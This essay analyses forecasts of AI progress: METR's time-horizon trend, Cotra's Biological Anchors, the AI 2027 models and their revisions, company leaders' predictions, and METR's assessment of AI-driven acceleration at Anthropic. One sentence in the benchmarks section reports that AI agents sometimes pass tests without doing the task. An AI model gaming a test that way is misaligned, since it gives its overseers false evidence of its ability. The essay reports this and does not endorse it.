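Until the spring of 2026, forecasters such as Todd could reasonably doubt that the faster trend would last, because no single model would have clearly departed from the old trend before then. A 40% speed-up shortens the doubling time from seven months to five, so each month the new trend gains 1/5 − 1/7, or about 0.057 of a doubling, on the old one. METR's error bars are often a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and the two trends take about 17 months from October 2024 to move that far apart.

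Results from several models can reveal the change sooner, because some of their errors cancel out. But all the models attempt the same tasks, so errors in the tasks don't cancel.

Forecasters revised their estimates at about the time this calculation suggests. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised tasks, the results of three new models and their own further analysis. The shorter doubling times brought forward the dates from their arrival model, which uses the time horizon as an input.

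*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic built the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The two versions describe the past about equally well but give different forecasts, because a jump adds its points once while a steeper slope adds more every year. A forecaster should give weight to both until there are more models to compare.

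### Saturation, contamination and training for the test

Every benchmark eventually stops being useful for measuring progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the version of its task suite released in January as nearly saturated. None of the tasks in that version was longer than 30 hours. Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to write them and then pay several experts to spend weeks on each. If each new model doubles the horizon, the cost of measuring the next one roughly doubles.

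Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions or answers in its training data. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it in many widely used tests. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private to prevent this. When it left out the public ones, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from twelve hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR suspects instead that the model is very good at optimisation tasks, which include several of the public ones. That is plausible, but a handful of tasks still accounted for nearly five hours of its record horizon.

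Companies can also improve scores without using the test questions by training models on similar problems. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the speed-up since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to verify. AI agents sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and correct the scores.

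### From tests to real work

Critics of the time horizon object that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize mistakes and must be automatically scorable. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and too many from its own circle. METR acknowledges most of the differences from real work, and its own research found that AI does worse on messier tasks. A biased sample of people would mostly affect the length of the horizons, not how fast they grow. The lack of realism is more serious, because AI may be improving at different rates on tidy and messy tasks.

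Naam tried to measure the gap between benchmark estimates and AI's performance inside AI companies. At Google, AI was 80% successful on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the figure was 16 minutes. Estimates based on the capabilities index were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times too long.

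The growth rate on real work is less clear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both can be true if agents are completing longer tasks while still making careless mistakes on short ones.

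The October figures also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. A company that wants to know when AI could run its research without people needs a separate trend for each type of work, and the date will depend on the slowest one.

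## Models that calculate an arrival date

A trend line can show when AI will reach a given score, but not which score would amount to human-level AI. Arrival models address this gap by estimating how much of something measurable, usually computation, human-level AI would need, and then calculating when developers will have that much. The resulting dates depend heavily on a few inputs that the modellers had to guess, so they are less precise than they look.

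### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known arrival model of the early 2020s, Biological Anchors. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked when a developer could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method had three steps:

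1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Project how spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms will change.
3. Find the probability, for each year, that developers can afford the computation.

The first step was the hardest, because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six comparisons with biology, each giving a different estimate of the computation needed. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists her median for each comparison and the weight she gave it.

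| Comparison | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like processing power, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
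| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six figures were far too low. For the neural-network comparisons, she used a formula:

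training computation = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations the model performs in the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second. Cotra's central figure was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain.
- H is the horizon length, the number of such seconds that developers must observe before they can tell whether a change has improved the model.
- P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14.
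- K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The formula multiplies everything else by H, so increasing H from one second to 12 days raises the requirement a millionfold.

For the second step, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

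### The input that was most wrong

Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose it must grow a millionfold before AI reaches some milestone, and the computation used in training triples each year. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 a year, and the wait is ln(1,000,000) / ln(3.9), or about ten years. If algorithms improve by 200% a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year, and the wait is about six years.

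Cotra's model had roughly this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with Epoch AI's figures for what happened. She was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she did not account for training runs getting longer, and she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when they improved by about 200%.

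A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the medium-horizon comparison required 300 billion times as much effective compute. At Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year and reaches that level in 2049. Raising only the rate of algorithmic progress, to 200% a year, brings the date forward to 2035. Using Epoch AI's figure of 10.7 times a year for total growth gives 2031. The calculation ignores Cotra's limits on spending and prices, and the burst of spending she expected before 2025, but the 2049 date is close to her own median.

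Cotra had warned that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate of progress, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on something nobody has yet built. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement.

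A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested, less charitably, that if Cotra had got the algorithmic rate right, social pressure might have led her to adjust other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again. We can't test this now, but any model with several guessed inputs carries the same risk, because the modeller can see the date while choosing the inputs.

More recent estimates of algorithmic progress agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. These may still be too low, because outsiders may be overestimating how much computation AI companies use. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of the computation used to train Claude models are typically too high. If so, the models'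 algorithms must be better than those estimates imply.

Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the same training would take at most about 7 × 10^28 operations with 2020 algorithms. This is more than the lifetime comparison requires but less than a thousandth of what the short-horizon one requires. So if AI able to take over research arrives in 2027, either algorithms have improved much faster than threefold a year, or Cotra gave too little weight to her lowest comparison.

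### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected strong AI at about the same time. The supercomputers arrived in 2008 without strong AI.

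Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. They also can't solve the problem by averaging several biological comparisons, because the computation evolution performed has no bearing on what an engineer needs.

Yudkowsky expected Cotra's model to give dates that were too late. He argued that knowledge usually accumulates and researchers look for the easiest route, so by 2050 they would be using methods that nobody knew in 2020. Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms by steadily reducing the computing power required, but Yudkowsky thought this badly misrepresented how algorithms improve. At her rate, algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. He found it absurd that a programmer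 could have reproduced the best AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006, before deep learning took off, just by using 50 times as much computing power.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that her median was thirty years away. Decades earlier, the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Yudkowsky called the algorithmic rate a "tunable" parameter that made it possible to get the usual answer from the model.

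His criticism of the algorithmic rate has held up very well. That rate was the model's worst error, and it made the date too late, as he predicted. His broader claim has held up less well, because companies did improve AI largely by training bigger neural networks with more computation, and Cotra's projection of that growth was good. Her model also didn't depend on developers using the methods of 2020. Epoch AI describes training one huge model as an unusually brute-force route, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives. Treating 2050 as this kind of limit would have misled readers less than treating it as the most likely date.

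### AI that speeds up AI research

Biological Anchors assumed that algorithms improve at a fixed rate, whatever AI can do. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model in which AI does part of the research, which speeds up its own improvement. The model starts from the share of economic tasks that AI could do. In his central estimate, effective compute must grow a hundredfold for that share to rise from 1% to 20%, and another ten-thousandfold for it to reach 100%. As the share rises, AI does more of the work of improving chips and algorithms, and investors put in more money. Astral Codex Ten reports that this change moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

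In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) put newer data into Davidson's model, whose original settings gave full automation of the economy in about 2040. Following Epoch AI, he raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5 to 12 times a year. He also assumed that the best AI of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which reduced the requirement for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32.

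| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The growth rate comes from measurements, but the figure of 2.5% is largely a guess. Crox says such estimates are hard to base on evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The guess changed the date more than the measurements did. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and trying other assumptions, he settled on a mean of 2030.

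The strength of the feedback is another uncertain input. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, so thousands of AI researchers might still have to wait for chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. That makes runaway progress from software alone less likely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the computation available for experiments drives algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, slower growth in computation also slows algorithmic progress and the growth of METR's time horizon. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out runaway software progress from the start.

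### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. This was faster than the group's median forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid take-off in AI abilities had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Others in the group expected it later, and the post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

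The group published calculations alongside the story. The first milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI as useful to a company as thirty copies of each of its human programmers, all working thirty times faster. The simpler of two methods started with METR's 80% time horizon, which the group put at 15 minutes, and assumed it would initially double every 4.5 months. Each forecaster then chose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and a second forecaster chose a month and a half.

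The curve's shape was another choice. Lifland gave 45% weight to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that get faster, and 10% to doublings that get slower, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the faster version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each threshold, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research.

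| Curve | To 1.5 months | To 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% faster | 29 months | 37 months |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the faster curve this difference changes the arrival date by only eight months. A forecaster who chooses that curve has therefore mostly determined the date, whichever threshold they use.

#### titotal's criticism

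In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examines the code and shows that the faster curve reaches infinity after a fixed time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. This holds for any starting horizon, so even an AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks would become a superhuman coder within 45 months. Although this limit depends on the 10% figure, the original model gave that figure no range of uncertainty.

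His other objections were about evidence. He fitted two accelerating curves about equally well to METR's eleven data points, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He also ran the model's research speed-up backwards and found that it implied AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of only 3% to 30% from AI tools. The second, more elaborate method seemed to use a curve fitted to RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, but the code left the curve out and used the forecasters' own dates for when AI would master the benchmark. Those dates differed considerably from the curve's.

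Lifland checked the article for factual errors, agreed with some of the criticisms and revised the write-up, but he still defends accelerating curves. He told AXRP that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length, so its time horizon will have no limit, which a constant doubling time can never produce. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. These are reasonable arguments for expecting growth to accelerate at some point, but they don't show when. He admits he originally chose the 10% because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and says that timelines forecasts will rest on intuition until people agree on a trend to extend.

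The group also replied that its model was the least bad one available. That may be true, but the least bad model can still be too poor to rely on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with the group on one point, arguing in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. A feedback loop that has barely started would indeed leave little trace in that data, but this also means the data can't be used to support it.

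Lifland later found a more serious mistake, which made the dates too early. The model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast and keep doing so. It didn't account for later gains taking more work because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the group replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model, which has an easier first milestone. This is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which must also match the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments, and the third is top-expert-dominating AI.

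In the model, ability depends on effective compute rather than on the date, so the time horizon grows more slowly if investment slows and faster if AI takes over research. Once AI has taken over research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends mainly on two numbers, β and M. To make software ten times more efficient, researchers must multiply their accumulated research effort by 10^β. The more efficient software produces better AI researchers, which multiply the rate of research effort by 10^M. If M is greater than β, each tenfold gain takes less time than the last. With made-up values of M = 1 and β = 0.8, each gain takes about 63% as long as the one before. If the two values are swapped, each takes about 58% longer.

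A small error in either β or M can therefore change the forecast from runaway progress to a gradual slowdown. The group estimates β from the history of AI since the early 2010s. It estimates M mostly from surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones, and from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields.

#### Three ways to find the requirement

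The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would take. Until August 2026 the group estimated this from time horizons, but its members disagreed about which horizon to require. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers.

Their favourite was the coding speed-up, and a simple version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

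The first number is very uncertain. A METR study measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thinks these are too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about four times in an April 2026 survey, and they may have been too enthusiastic. Changing only this number gives:

| Present speed-up | Automated coder |
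|---|---|
| 1.04 times | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 times | May 2029 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 |
| 4 times | September 2027 |

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method without seeing the other results.

### The revisions

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts several times a year. Comparing them takes some care because the milestone they predict changes. The table gives median dates. The forecasts since August 2026 assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can.

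| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Rapid take-off (Kokotajlo) or AGI (Lifland) | 2028 | about 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
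| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates became later in December 2025, even though an automated coder is an easier milestone than AGI. Correcting the research speed-up was one of the main reasons.

The forecast dates moved earlier in April, partly because METR measured faster growth. The AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That lower requirement reflects his judgement of what the milestone requires rather than measured progress towards it. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total revision.

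In August the group said that its dates had hardly changed, although Kokotajlo's had moved earlier by about seven months. It also compared events with *AI 2027* and estimated that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, up from about 65% in the spring. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At the pace estimated in August, it would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028. This check is useful because it tests predictions that the group wrote down in advance. However, the group assessed its own predictions, and a single figure for pace combines very different measures, such as benchmark scores, revenue and the size of data centres.

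The November revision was the largest. Its main cause was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months *ahead* of the story. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

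| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

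The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. The last method also relies on an unusual minority of model runs. The group runs its model thousands of times with different inputs and keeps only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, which less than 4% of the runs using Kokotajlo's inputs had reached by November 2026. In those runs, AI typically already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, and if it were 1.3 times, the group would have kept the wrong runs. Lifland and colleagues also noted that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

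### Learning or instability

A forecast that never changes ignores new evidence. But forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which direction their next revision will go, and the same applies to the surveys of AI researchers.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an automated coder will exist by the end of 2028, and a report on AI progress is due next month. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the report will show rapid progress, in which case she will raise her estimate to 70%. To be consistent, she must plan to lower it to 30% if it does not, because 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. She knows her forecast will change, but she expects the average change to be zero.

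This rule applies to probabilities, but a median date can keep moving later even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Someone who gives AGI a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year will always have a median about thirty years away. Each year without AGI moves that date a year later, and the forecaster may still be perfectly calibrated. A long run of thirty-year forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of bad reasoning than Platt's joke implies.

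In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier three times. It is reassuring that the dates have moved in both directions and that the group gives its reasons, several of which were new measurements or corrected mistakes. We should also expect large revisions from forecasters who are this uncertain. In August Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90% chance on one by October 2070. With a range of 43 years, one good piece of evidence can easily move the median by three years.

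The size of the November revision is still a reason to doubt the model. Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance to an event that seemed to have happened within three months. This could be bad luck, but Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model and couldn't firmly conclude what had gone wrong. Until they do, the new dates come partly from a model that has just failed and partly from simple extrapolations.

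Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revision but thought the group should have made a large part of it months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace. He asked what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find. If he is right, 4% was far too low in August, and the group broke the rule against foreseeable revisions. The group could reply that AI companies have reasons to exaggerate, so an outside estimate deserves more weight. In April it had noted that some company researchers expected automated research sooner than it did, and had chosen to give their view little weight. That was reasonable, but it meant that one report could change the forecast a lot.

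Mowshowitz also warned against overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks any plan should work whether or not one arrives that year. Cotra's median could not be checked for thirty years, but the group's forecast for 2027 can be scored in about thirteen months unless companies or governments slow development.

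## What AI companies say and what outsiders can check

The newest forecasts rely heavily on one outside report about one company, because the companies that build AI hold most of the evidence on how fast it is improving. Their staff see new systems months before the public does. The companies also benefit when people believe a breakthrough is near, because that belief attracts investors, customers and recruits. A company leader's forecast therefore deserves both more attention and more suspicion than an ordinary expert's. Earlier predictions give some idea of how much attention and suspicion are warranted.

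### Five predictions by company leaders

| Who, where and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, on X, March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, in an essay, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly true, mostly in programming |
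| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in a public talk, March 2025 | In three to six months, AI will be writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed; a late, partial success at Anthropic |
| Altman, in an essay, June 2025 | 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | End of 2026 | True |
| Altman, on X, October 2025 | OpenAI's goals are an "automated AI research intern" and then a "true automated AI researcher" | September 2026 and March 2028 | First has no agreed test; second not yet due |

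Altman's June 2025 prediction is the clearest success. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem more than three months before his deadline. His January prediction is much harder to judge, because its wording, "may," allows for either outcome. AI was assisting with only a small share of American work by the end of 2025, and Todd saw no large effect on total output even in late 2026.

Amodei's prediction, which was not limited to his own company, had not come true by its deadline. In October 2025 he maintained that it had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products. Unless the two claims count code differently, that figure is hard to reconcile with 90% eight months earlier. It is also unaudited, and Anthropic published it days after filing to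 go public.

Musk's record is the weakest of the three. In January 2026 he made a new prediction, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. AI is now better than people at proving theorems, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

Company leaders rarely attach a probability to a prediction. One exception is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the investors' news site Futu, in May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds better AI, would happen by the end of 2028. If people can agree on whether it has happened, his forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16 if it has and 0.36 if it hasn't.

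### Todd's discount

Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts by assuming that what they expect in six months will take six to 18 months. He says this would have worked pretty well over the 18 months to October 2026.

The five predictions fit this rule, but tripling a deadline makes it much easier to meet. Amodei's six months become 18, which runs to September 2026. Anthropic reached 80% before then, but that is one company keen on AI, and he predicted 90% everywhere. Altman's novel insights arrived on time. Musk gave himself about 21 months, and tripling that takes him to the middle of 2029, so under the rule it is too early to call him wrong. The rule also doesn't help with predictions that will never come true.

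Todd also derived the ratio from a period of unusually fast AI progress. If it held over longer periods, which he doesn't claim, OpenAI's automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and January 2033. That range is too wide for most planning, but it does at least support treating leaders' dates as too early rather than made up.

### When a company gains by sounding slow

AI companies may also have a reason to understate progress. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and the company has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own research by the time it reaches that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible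 cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that an unpublished version stated this less firmly. It gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

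Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The wording still mattered, because a reader of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in a share-sale filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and said in a later filing that it had met it. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, which is one reason to take it more seriously than a post on X.

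### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence for the larger claim, that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, gains from better algorithms, staff numbers and surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

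METR's figure of 1.9 times, from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, depends partly on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's own published estimate was about 1.7 before it added the most recent of these models. Weighing all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. METR's estimate covers only tasks where it is clear what counts as success.

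METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI is then multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, the figure behind the AI Futures Project's November revision.

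Most of the reasons for the 80% figure are secret. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster.

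The public can see some of the supporting evidence. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. By August, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under supervision. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, although it revised its view of bottlenecks several times as more data came in.

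### Other explanations for the speed-up

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate from benchmarks ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores understated its models, so that part of the rise was catching up, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

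The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but by a different method. He treats the Mythos models as a one-off jump, because they came from a much bigger training run. If AI still accounted for 80% of the rise, it would be multiplying progress by only about 1.3.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises an objection that is harder to answer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in late 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants for that speedup, because the assistants weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up that way in 2024, but it did by about the same amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

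METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the faster pace in late 2025, but thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on evidence other than the benchmark scores, and that this evidence was redacted. He may be right, but readers can't check without seeing it. New models will provide a better test. If AI is driving the acceleration, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve. If the cause was a late gain from reasoning models, the pace should stay at roughly double its earlier rate.

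### Feeling faster and being faster

METR has particular reason to be wary of what employees say about their own productivity. In a 2025 trial, it asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Sarma and colleagues cite this result as a warning against relying on subjective reports.

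That trial tested tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. In METR's February 2026 progress report, newer data suggested that AI did speed programmers up. Programmers who had returned from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less, though the error ranges for both groups included no effect. The method was also becoming less reliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks, and those who benefited most from it were the most likely to stay away.

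Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. In April 2026, they estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. By the autumn, users of its best internal model reported an average of about 12 times in informal polls, which The Indian Express says was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to the April figure. It argued that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do equally well with its AI or with staff who worked four times as fast without it, and called this very unlikely. METR (2026) also considered an earlier Anthropic survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed.

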